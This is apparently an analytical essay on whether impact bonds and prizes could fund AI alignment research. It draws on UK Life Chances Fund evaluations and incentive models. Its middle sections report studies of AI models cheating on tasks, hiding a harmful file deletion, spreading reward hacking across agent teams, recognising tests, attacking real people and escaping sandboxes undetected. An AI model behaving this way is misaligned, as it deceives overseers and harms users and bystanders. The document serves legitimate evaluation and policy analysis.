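| Wellbeing and stability | £9.4m | 42% |
| Finding and keeping accommodation | £7.1m | 32% |
| Pandemic grants, not tied to outcomes | £3.3m | 15% |
| Work, education, training and volunteering | £2.7m | 12% |

The project recorded 39,572 outcomes, and 12,411 of them, nearly a third, were wellbeing assessments. An assessment may help a support worker plan, but it does not make the client better off. At first the payers also demanded so much evidence that staff found the requirements burdensome and sometimes intrusive for clients. The payers later relaxed the rules and let people certify some results themselves, which made the work easier but weakened the evidence for those results.

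### What the fund cost to run

Central government spent £52 million on the fund, excluding £9 million that it moved to two other schemes. About £42 million went on outcome payments, leaving roughly £10 million for administration, evaluation and other grants. That £10 million is a fifth of central government's spending on the fund, and equivalent to 8% of all outcome payments, including those made with local money. It doesn't include the time that councils and charities spent on negotiation and reporting.

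Applying was expensive too. *Transforming Public Services* (Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi, 2026), a synthesis of the evaluations, records 197 expressions of interest and 109 full applications; 29 projects went ahead. The fund gave 97 development grants, worth £3.7 million in total, to applicants who needed technical advice. That comes to about £38,000 per grant, or £128,000 for each project that started.

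Once projects were running, their reported overheads looked small. In Kirklees, investment, management and evaluation made up 1.7% of the project's total costs. But projects interpreted the cost categories differently, and this figure probably understates the work of coordinating nine providers. In the mental health employment projects, running the contracts cost about 6% less than forecast because investment cost less than expected. Management cost more than expected, partly because the contracts were complicated and had to be explained constantly.

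### Did the financing make the difference?

One of the fund's aims was to find out whether impact bonds work better than ordinary contracts. But the government did not set up comparison sites, and the evaluators could compare results directly in only one place.

That place was Kirklees, in West Yorkshire. In 2019 the council moved almost all its housing support providers from fixed fees to a contract that paid for outcomes. The evaluators used government employment and benefit records to match clients of the new service with similar clients of the old one. In each of the next two years, the new service's clients were 5 or 6 percentage points more likely to be in work. They were also 6 to 10 points more likely to stay off the housing part of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for up to 18 months. They earned about £500 more in the first year and £400 more in the second, but the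 differences were not statistically significant.

This is the best result for impact bonds in the fund, and the cost per person was also lower, at £3,236 compared with £4,856 under the old contract. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the service and the financing, because the council changed much more than the form of payment. A new company coordinated the providers, a central database tracked their work, and staff could draw on a £250,000 fund for clients' individual needs. From 2020 the project also built on clients' strengths and let them shape their own support. The two groups of clients also faced different job markets and benefit rules, because they entered the service in different years.

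Part of the saving came from giving each worker more clients. In staff surveys reported in *Kirklees Better Outcomes Partnership* (2025), the average caseload rose from 14 under the old contract to 21 near the end of the new one. The share of working time that staff spent with clients fell from 55% to 46%. In a 37-hour week, each client would get about 49 minutes instead of 87. Results improved anyway, so the time may have been better spent. Interviewees credited more flexible ways of meeting clients, including online.

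The staff had mixed feelings about the targets. One worker found it contradictory to be told that outcomes should arise naturally while managers were "setting targets every week". Yet 96% of front-line staff said clients' preferences strongly influenced the support they gave, and only 46% said the same of the need to achieve an outcome. The evaluators looked for signs that staff had favoured easy clients and neglected difficult ones, and found none in the middle or later stages.

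The five mental health employment projects would have made a cleaner test. They all used Individual Placement and Support, a well-researched method that finds people a job first and then trains them in it, and other areas offered the same method under ordinary contracts. But the evaluators could not get data from those areas, so they instead ran what they called an exploratory analysis of whether larger outcome payments were associated with better results. Each extra £1,000 was associated with a roughly 20% higher likelihood of achieving the outcome, and people also found jobs sooner when payments were larger. Payers may have set higher prices where they expected the service to do well, so the larger payments may not have caused the better results.

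Interviews showed that front-line staff often did not know about the outcome payments and said they wanted to help their clients. The payments did influence Social Finance, the intermediary that managed the contracts. Its managers studied the data, set achievable goals and encouraged the providers, without passing on the financial pressure. Anastasiu and colleagues think this protected the staff's own motivation. But Social Finance also gave less attention to projects that had reached their payment caps, even though more help might have led to jobs for more people.

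An alignment funder could copy this arrangement by rewarding a research manager for results and paying the researchers fixed salaries. The manager would have a reason to find computing time or end a failing project, and the researchers would not lose income through bad luck. The funder would still need a good measure of the manager's results.

### What payers and providers wanted to keep

Evidence for impact bonds also comes from the people who used them. In the fund's final survey, published as *Life Chances Fund evaluation* (2025), 88% of respondents said the bond had already improved their ability to serve clients. Large majorities of providers thought measuring performance had improved decisions and accountability. The main complaint was that the bond diverted time and resources, though fewer providers reported this than in the previous survey. Only 94 of the 247 people invited took part,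 and they may have been unusually committed to their projects.

Payers and providers ranked eight possible accomplishments of the bonds. Both groups put the expansion of successful services near the top, and payers put extra funding first. Both put market discipline and risk transfer last. Those two benefits are the most closely tied to the financing, so respondents seem to have valued the bonds mainly because they brought more money for services that already worked.

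Of the 34 local payers surveyed, who could choose several answers, 41% expected to keep all or part of the service without an outcome contract of this kind, 24% expected the bond or a similar one to continue, and 29% wanted such a bond if they could find the money. These figures are less decisive than the survey's summary, according to which most respondents expected services to continue without the bond. Eleven of the 29 projects continued with local funding after the central money ended, although in many cases the payers had agreed to this from the start.

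More than half of the payers planned to keep paying for outcomes in some form, and about as many wanted longer contracts. Most providers planned to give front-line staff more freedom. A funder can also offer freedom and long contracts through grants. Defenders of the bonds can reply that Kirklees Council had not offered the same freedom under its old contract, and that paying only for results may be what persuades a public body to stop controlling the details. This seems plausible for councils, but it matters less for a private foundation, which can already make flexible multi-year grants.

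Better coordination and data may be harder to keep. In Kirklees, the evaluators gave much of the credit to the company that coordinated the providers and to its shared database. Yet only 8% of payers in the survey planned to fund a coordinator in future, and the same share planned to set up a central data system. Some may already have had a suitable system, but otherwise most payers intended to drop some of the features that had probably helped most.

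The government has drawn a favourable conclusion, and in July 2025 it announced the Better Futures Fund, which will put £500 million into similar contracts for children and families over ten years. If the government randomly assigned some areas to receive the same services under ordinary grants, it could find out whether the contracts themselves improve outcomes, which the Life Chances Fund left open.

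### Could investors carry the risk for alignment researchers?

Some investors in the Life Chances Fund lost money. According to the *Life Chances Fund final report*, the median return on 14 completed investments was £1.04 per pound, and a quarter of them returned 74p or less. Better Society Capital, the largest institutional investor in this market, expects a low-to-mid single-digit annual return on its impact bonds overall. These investors accept modest returns because they care about the social results, and they mostly backed services whose costs and likely effects they could estimate.

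Alignment research would be much harder to price. Suppose investors advance £1 million to a research team, want an expected return of 10% a year, and receive nothing unless the team succeeds. If it succeeds, they need a payment of £1 million × 1.1ᵗ ÷ *p*, where *t* is the number of years they wait and *p* is the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 5 years | Paid after 10 years |
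|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £1.5m | £2.0m | £3.2m |
| 50% | £2.4m | £3.2m | £5.2m |
| 10% | £12.1m | £16.1m | £25.9m |

An established employment service might belong in the top left of this table, while an ambitious attempt to detect deception in AI models could easily belong in the bottom row. Backing 50 such teams instead of one would make a total loss very unlikely, but investors would still need a payment of about £16 million for each success after five years. Payments for early milestones would shorten the wait, as they did in the Life Chances Fund. In research, though, an early milestone would usually be a completed experiment or a paper, so the funder would be paying for outputs again.

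Investors would need to estimate the chance of success to set a price, and small errors would matter. A team with a 5% chance needs twice the reward of one with a 10% chance, and few people could tell the two apart. The people best able to judge are experienced researchers and grantmakers, who are already in short supply. A bond would therefore move much of the work of choosing teams from grantmakers to investors, without removing it. This could still help if it attracted capable new judges with their own money at stake. Impact certificates, which let investors buy a share of a project's later reward, also depend on attracting such judges.

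The investors and the funder would also have to agree on a baseline. In Peterborough, evaluators could compare participants with similar prisoners who had received no support. A research discovery has no such comparison group, so the parties would have to estimate whether another team, perhaps inside an AI company, would soon have found the same thing. Investors and researchers gain if the baseline assumes little progress without them, but the funder then pays more. The AI companies may know most about what they would have done anyway, but they have their own interests in the answer.

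An independent panel could set the baseline before the work began. But suppose the target is a certain success rate at catching deceptive behaviour, and a year later a new model makes existing detection methods much more accurate. If the baseline stays fixed, the funder pays for progress the team did not make. If the panel can raise it, good work may earn nothing, and investors will ask for a higher return to cover that risk. Projects in the Life Chances Fund changed their targets and prices in response to events, but their payers were buying hundreds of similar results. A research team with a single result to sell would have less room to negotiate.

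An impact bond would be easier to arrange for routine safety work, such as running established tests on many models, because investors could estimate the costs and would wait only months for payment. But the provider might need only an ordinary business loan. A loan might also be enough for donors who cannot sell their Anthropic shares before spring 2027. Under an impact bond, investors could pay researchers now and collect from the donors later. But if the donors guaranteed repayment whatever the research found, the researchers would get their money just as early, and nobody would have to price the chance of a discovery.

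## Whether progress in alignment research can be measured well enough to pay for

A contract for alignment research has to name something that an outsider can check by an agreed date, whoever bears the risk of failure. Preventing a catastrophe doesn't qualify, because a funder couldn't check whether a project had helped prevent one, even decades later.

Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which would be an enormous achievement. The chance of avoiding one rises from 90% to 91%. The payment would probably matter to people only if there were no catastrophe. In that case, a funder who began with even odds that the programme had worked should now put the odds at 91 to 90, a probability of about 50.3%.

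Any contract therefore has to pay for a stand-in, and each of the obvious candidates has a weakness that an ambitious researcher could exploit.

| Stand-in | What it tracks | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | Output, and other researchers' attention | Whether anyone acts on the work | Split one result into several papers, or trade citations |
| Adoption by developers | Whether people who build models find the work useful | Private use, and whether models become safer | Ask a friendly company for a public acknowledgement |
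| Benchmark scores | Behaviour in set situations | Behaviour everywhere else | Train the model on the test |
| Expert verdicts | Any quality the experts can see | Whatever they have no access to | Play to the judges' tastes, or control the evidence |
| Forecasts | Expected effects, including distant ones | Errors that nobody can discover in time | Lobby the forecasters |
| Machine-checked proofs | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions fit a real model | Prove an easy or empty version of the theorem |

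### Papers, citations and adoption

Papers and citations are the easiest outputs to count. One critic of AI safety grantmakers, who has run a policy organisation, points out that a funder can see whether a paper appeared, whether colleagues found it insightful and how often they cited it, but learns little about whether it made a catastrophe less likely. The critic had policy papers in mind, but the same is true of technical papers. Researchers published many papers on sparse autoencoders before many lost interest in them, so a funder paying per citation would have paid the most when the field's hopes were highest.

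Adoption is closer to what funders want, but it is hard to observe. The forecasting company FutureSearch has estimated the chances that various AI safety projects will achieve a stated result, usually some documented use of their work, by the end of 2028. One project is Transluce, which makes tools for analysing records of what models do. According to FutureSearch, many of the relevant organisations already use these tools in private. But the project counts as a success only if two of them name Transluce in an official evaluation after 1 August 2026, and companies tend to name the outside firms that test their models rather than the makers of the tools. A contract on those terms might pay Transluce nothing even if many of the intended users had adopted its tools.

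The funder could instead accept the company's private confirmation that it uses the tool. But then a company that gets a free tool decides whether the toolmaker gets paid, and it has little reason to refuse a favour when it loses nothing by granting it. FutureSearch guards against favours in its forecast for AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers, by excluding any adoption that involves a co-author, a hire or a passing citation. This is sensible for a forecast, but in a contract it would also exclude cases where research reaches a company because the company hires the researcher, which is one of the ordinary routes.

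### What benchmark scores follow

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It is cheap to run and produces a score within days, so it is the closest stand-in for a vaccination count. But doubts about benchmarks predate the current models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined many language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, so a company could raise its safety scores simply by building a stronger model. Stronger models did worse on other safety measures. For example, they contained more knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

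A funder who pays for a score that rises with general capability will mostly pay for progress that AI companies would have made anyway. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to report how strongly a benchmark's scores correlate with general capability, and to prefer benchmarks where the correlation is low.

Much of the testing in 2026 concerns cheating, or reward hacking, in which a model passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in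 shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
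| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be noise. They also don't look like a simple by-product of capability, because two models in Google's Gemini 4 family differ by more than a factor of two. The test seems to measure something developers can change, which is what a funder would want.

A contract needs more than a ranking, though, and a second test gives different numbers. The LessWrong author peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's models on a benchmark of honeypots, tasks that contain a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan puts both models at 4.1%. peralice calls the work tentative, and both tests could be right, since they use different tasks. But a team paid for each point of improvement would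 earn very different sums depending on which test the contract named.

Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or on another AI model as judge, and that both can be unreliable. peralice at first thought some of the cheating verdicts on Fable 5.2 were errors by the automatic grader, because the model's account of its work looked honest. On closer reading, the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the model's code, and the difference mattered. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Efroni plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect, which makes the count of cheating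 reliable, but only for those shortcuts.

Most such tests also examine one model working alone, while companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A model could therefore earn a prize for good behaviour on a solo test and still cheat often when a customer uses it in a team.

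Funders care about petty cheating mainly because it may be a sign of something worse, a view stated in the headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives this some support. It describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is a good reason to avoid teaching models to cheat, but it is weaker evidence that a model trained out of petty cheating is safe in serious matters.

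### When a model recognises the test

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It did not necessarily conclude that it was, or act differently as a result. In the technical report behind that summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. Funders would face the same problem if they tested Chinese models. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that within a few months these models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do.

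How much this distorts scores is less clear. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

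Other experiments have found effects in both directions. peralice added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made its results substantially better if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worse if it was wrong.

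Models can also behave much worse while believing that nothing is real. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from better recognition of tests. A funder who had promised to pay for the improvement would have to settle that dispute first.

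Some models behave better in tests than they otherwise would, but the size of the difference varies between models, and some may behave worse in tests. The funder therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

Tests built from real events provide evidence on the other side. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into evaluations and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour once the model was in use. OpenAI has also tested new models by replaying conversations from earlier real use, which seems to make the models much less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Before it could observe the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of them. So a safety score can track real behaviour when the test resembles real use closely enough. But the necessary records belong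 to the AI companies, so a foundation that wanted to pay an outside team on such a score would need a company to supply the data and probably to run the test.

### A contract for less cheating

Suppose a funder offers £5 million to the first team that gets a particular model's cheating rate on a public test below 1%. Anyone can download the model's weights and work on it. The model currently cheats in 20% of runs, both on the test and in real use. The winning team reduces the model's cheating rate on the test to 0.8%. The value of this result to the funder depends on things the test doesn't measure, such as how often the model now cheats in real use.

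| What happened | Test score | Cheating in real use | Fall in real cheating | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team knew the test and trained on its scenarios | 0.8% | 15% | 5 points | £1m |
| The test was hidden, and the model behaves the same everywhere | 0.8% | 0.8% | 19.2 points | £260,000 |
| The test was hidden, but the model often recognises it | 0.8% | 3.9% | 16.1 points | £310,000 |
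| The test was hidden, and the model learned only to recognise tests | 0.8% | 20% | None | No benefit at any price |

The first row shows a hypothetical case where the published scenarios cover a quarter of the ways the model cheats in real use. Training removes nearly all of that quarter but leaves the other three quarters. The team has done nothing dishonest, since it did what the contract required.

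A hidden test removes this shortcut, which is one reason Gray Swan keeps its test items private. The team has to find a method that works on scenarios it has never seen. If the funder wrote scenarios that resemble real use, the second row is good value for the money. But the test becomes less secret with each entry, because the team learns a little about what it contains.

The third row applies the ratio that peralice found for Fable 5.2, which cheated almost five times as often without the line about a benchmark. Even at that ratio, the funder gets most of what it wanted. The last row is the dangerous one, because a team could produce that result unintentionally. If training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, the model may learn only what tests look like.

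Luck also affects which models pass. Imagine that the test has 125 runs, so a model passes if it cheats no more than once. If runs are independent, a model whose true rate of cheating is 2% will pass about 28% of the time, and a team that may take the test three times has a 63% chance of passing at least once. A model whose true rate is 0.5% will fail about 13% of the time. With 2,000 independent runs, the funder could almost always tell these two models apart. But it would need many new scenarios, because repeating the same 25 scenarios mainly shows how the model behaves in those 25.

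The contract also has to define which runs count. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, the rate over all runs would be about 16%. Either rate is legitimate, but a team paid according to the rate over all runs could improve its score by making the model refuse more often, including refusing harmless requests from customers.

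Finally, the funder has to ask what would have happened without the prize. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 0.8% on Gray Swan's test. If a funder had offered the £5 million in the summer of 2026 for any model, OpenAI could perhaps have claimed it with a product it was building to sell anyway. Customers dislike agents that fake their work, so companies already have a commercial reason to reduce the kinds of cheating that customers notice.

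### Expert verdicts and forecasts

Experts can consider what a benchmark leaves out, including whether a model seemed to recognise the benchmark, but they still depend on what they are able to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

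A contract that paid alignment researchers for a verdict of low risk would have paid out here, largely because the models were too weak to do great harm. The verdict on the next model might be the opposite, even if the researchers had done excellent work in the meantime.

More access helps but does not guarantee a clear answer. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both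 sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

This is useful for assessing risk, and it would probably be foolish to demand more certainty than the evidence allows. But a prize jury has to decide yes or no, and it can't pay a team because a claim is "plausible". The losing teams will also want to see the evidence, some of which may belong to a company that can't publish it.

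Forecasts would let a funder pay for effects that nobody has seen yet. One advocate of pull funding imagines rewarding a cheap security measure if independent forecasters with strong records judge that it cuts the risk of model theft by some percentage. Forecasters can also compare a project's prospects with and without a grant. FutureSearch does this by estimating each outcome at several levels of funding, including none. For Timaeus, an interpretability group that has merged into the new organisation Resolution, FutureSearch estimates that recent large grants greatly reduce the effect of any further small grant.

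Forecasts are harder to use when they concern catastrophe itself. Suppose a good project lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and 20 forecasters give estimates of the total risk that typically vary by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average will still typically be off by about 2.2 points, more than 200 times the effect of the project. Asking the forecasters to estimate that effect directly would give the funder their opinion of the project's value, which a grantmaker already provides, and no later event would show who had been right. A researcher whose pay depended on that opinion would also have reason to spend time persuading the forecasters.

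Forecasts of nearer events, such as adoption by 2028, can be checked when the date arrives, but they share any flaws in the measure of adoption.

### Problems that AI researchers can already work on

The reader who objected that many alignment problems lack robust measures also said that where a good measure exists, AI agents may already be able to do the research. The reader's example was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. An AI agent can try a variation, check the score, keep what helps and repeat this thousands of times, without a salary or a prize.

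*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the safety lab Apollo Research, builds a funding plan on the same idea. Its author thinks that almost any part of monitoring, which means catching a model that misbehaves, can become a "number-go-up-game" for coding agents. A funder might start with $5 million, including $3 million for computing. If the team could show that some measure of safety kept improving as it spent more, the funder would give $14 million, and then $108 million. Most of this money would pay for work done by machines. If £50,000 of computing would raise a score as much as a £5 million prize, a funder who offers the prize pays a hundred times too much, even if the improvement is real. The human entrants would probably use the same agents.

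The same author finds that models are much worse at conceptual work, such as having good ideas about why a model might deceive its developers. Training them for this work is also hard, because the tasks are fuzzy and only someone who understands the subject can grade them. So people seem to be needed most on the problems where progress is hardest to measure, which are also the hardest for a funder to write into a contract.

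The evidence is mixed on whether a higher score means anything outside the test. OpenAI's improvements on tests drawn from real incidents carried over to real use. Fable 5.2 did extremely well on nearly all of peralice's honeypots, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with known flaws, doing much of its work outside the part that the test measured. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that its behaviour had changed most on recognisable honeypots. Both companies were improving models they know well. Agents that pursue a score around the clock would explore far more ways of raising it, including useless ones. The Apollo author accepts that this may happen to every measure, and suggests stopping any programme where it does. Stopping is easier with a grant paid in stages than with a prize, because the sponsor of a prize has already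 promised the money.

Advocates of prizes have an answer to the argument from automation. One writes that AI systems doing research do best when each small improvement raises the score, and worst when the goal is explicit but nobody knows how to reach it. Prizes are meant for the second kind of problem. This answer has become weaker since AI systems became good at proving stated theorems, where the goal is completely explicit and half a proof may earn nothing. It still has some force for hardware, because somebody has to build it.

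### Results that others can check

A better reply to the sceptics is that funders can pay for smaller results that outsiders can check, without having to measure alignment as a whole. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest example. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a funder can reward the proof without understanding it or trusting its author, whether that author is a person or an AI system.

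A proof-checking program can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Suppose a funder pays for a proof that a model never reveals a certain password. If the formal statement forbids only that exact string, a model that prints the password backwards satisfies it. If the statement rests on assumptions that contradict each other, anything follows from them, so even a correct proof is worthless. The funder would have to write the statement itself and have experts check it for flaws before announcing a reward. Even then, the proof would probably concern a simplified system or a new model built specially to have a provable property, and it might not apply to any of the models that companies sell.

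Progress on prototypes is easier to measure. Delaney put devices that check what a data centre's chips are doing at the top of the list for prizes. A buyer could test such a device by installing it, attempting a forbidden training run and seeing whether the device stops it. It is harder to find out whether a determined opponent could get round the device, but the funder can pay for that result too, by offering money to anyone who defeats it.

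Such bounties are already common for AI models. Gray Swan has held 19 public contests since September 2024 in which people try to make models break their rules, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Showing that a safeguard can be broken takes only one working attack, so it is much easier to verify than a claim that the safeguard will hold against every attack. Sponsors may end up paying for a hundred small variations on the same trick, but they can handle that with a rule against duplicates.

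A funder could reasonably pay for a device that has survived six months of attacks by well-paid attackers, or for a theorem whose statement has survived the same treatment. Neither would show how much safer the world has become, since governments or companies would still have to install the device or build models that fit the theorem. But people can see and debate this gap between result and goal beforehand, which they can't do with a score on a test that the model may have recognised.

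### What grantmakers can learn without a measure

The shortage of good measures is also a problem for people who make advance grants. The critic who doubted the value of counting citations compares them with funders of malaria programmes, who can check what happened to malaria among the people they served, see which grants did best, and gradually learn which ways of choosing grants work. AI safety grantmakers get very little of this feedback, because many of the effects that matter lie far in the future and the final outcome either happens or doesn't. On this view, years of experience may make grantmakers more confident without improving their choices.

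The critic was writing about grants for AI policy, where feedback is probably scarcer than in technical research. A grantmaker who funds a monitoring tool can at least find out whether it catches misbehaving models in new tests. But the complaint still weakens the case for relying on Coefficient Giving's long experience, because nobody can reliably tell which of its grants reduced the risk.

The critic proposes that funders write down and weight their goals before looking at applications, as American funders of homelessness services do, and explain any decision that departs from the scores. A funder could also record the same few proxies for progress for every grant: who used the work, how it performed on tests the team had not seen, and what outside experts thought of it two years later. None of these measures has to determine payments. Gavi's vaccination records were reliable until countries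 were paid based on them, so a research funder that wants accurate figures has a reason to keep at least some of them out of its contracts.

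## Whether outcome payments push out exploratory research

Even if a funder can measure outcomes well, paying for them may draw people away from exploratory research, because nobody can write a contract for a discovery that nobody has thought of.

Outcome payments could push out exploratory research in three ways, which critics often treat as one danger. Consider a researcher who studies why models deceive people. A large prize for chip-verification devices might lead the researcher to change subject. With a bonus for results within the subject, the researcher might choose a reliable technique over an untried one, because a failed year would now cost money. Or the researcher might run the same experiments as before, but gradually come to see them as a way of earning the bonus and lose interest when it ends.

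Prizes are meant to move researchers to new topics, so switching does harm only if they leave more valuable work, as in the multitask model. How overcautious researchers become depends largely on when the funder pays and what happens after a failure, and the funder can change both. If researchers lost interest in the work itself, that would be harder to repair, because the loss could continue after the payments ended.

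### Paying someone to try an untested method

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how an employer should pay a worker to try something new. In each of two periods, the worker can shirk, use a known method, or try a new one whose chance of success is uncertain. Each period ends in success or failure. The new method looks worse than the known one at first, but would look better after a success. Exploring therefore means trying the new method in the first period, then keeping it if it succeeds and going back to the known method if it fails.

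Suppose a known method succeeds in half of all years, for an average of one success over two years. An untried method has a 40% chance of success in the first year and, if it succeeds, an 80% chance in the second. A researcher who tries the new method, and returns to the known one if it fails, can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 successes. Exploring lowers expected successes by 0.1 in the first year and raises them by 0.12 in the second. That gain recurs every year afterward, so over ten years exploring would produce about six successes instead of five.

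The funder would therefore like the researcher to explore. The researcher's own choice depends on the payment rule.

| Payment rule | Average pay, known method | Average pay, exploring |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 for each success | £100,000 | £102,000 |
| The same, but the contract ends after a first-year failure | £75,000 | £72,000 |
| £200,000 for a success in the first year | £100,000 | £80,000 |
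| £200,000 for a success in the second year | £100,000 | £124,000 |
| £400,000 for success in both years | £100,000 | £128,000 |

With an ordinary bonus for each success, a researcher earns only £2,000 more on average by exploring. That may not be enough to persuade them, because exploring also raises the chance of earning nothing from 25% to 30%, and a new method usually takes more effort. If they can lose the contract after one bad year, the known method pays better. Paying for late success gives them a much stronger reason to explore, because they lose nothing by failing in the first year and can use what they learned.

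The best contract in Manso's model pays nothing for an early success, because the known method is more likely to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

If the new method is unlikely to work, the contract may even pay for an early failure. In Manso's diagrams, the new method has a 30% chance of success at first and 70% after a success. A worker who tries it therefore fails in the first period 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the known method, so failure is some evidence that the worker tried it. Paying for failure alone would encourage shirking, so the contract also includes a large reward for two successes. But with these numbers, exploring yields an average of only 0.86 successes over two periods, compared with one for the known method,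 and would take about five periods to become worthwhile.

The employer has to promise all this at the start. Encouraging exploration through a series of one-period contracts costs more, and in some cases is impossible.

Manso's model assumes that the employer can't see which method the worker uses. The sponsor of an open prize often can't either, but a grantmaker who reads proposals and talks to researchers can choose to fund the untried method. The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a success, so it explains caution in choosing methods but doesn't cover research that might reveal a new goal.

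### An experiment with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and mentioned that other locations might need a very different one. The best location was a school, but only with sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. Anyone who moved the stand without changing the recipe would probably lose money at first.

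The groups differed only in how Ederer and Manso paid them. Each 100 francs of the experiment's currency was worth a dollar.

| Payment | Participants | Share at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round, whatever the profit | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profit from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profit from the last ten rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
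| The same threat, with 250 francs if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

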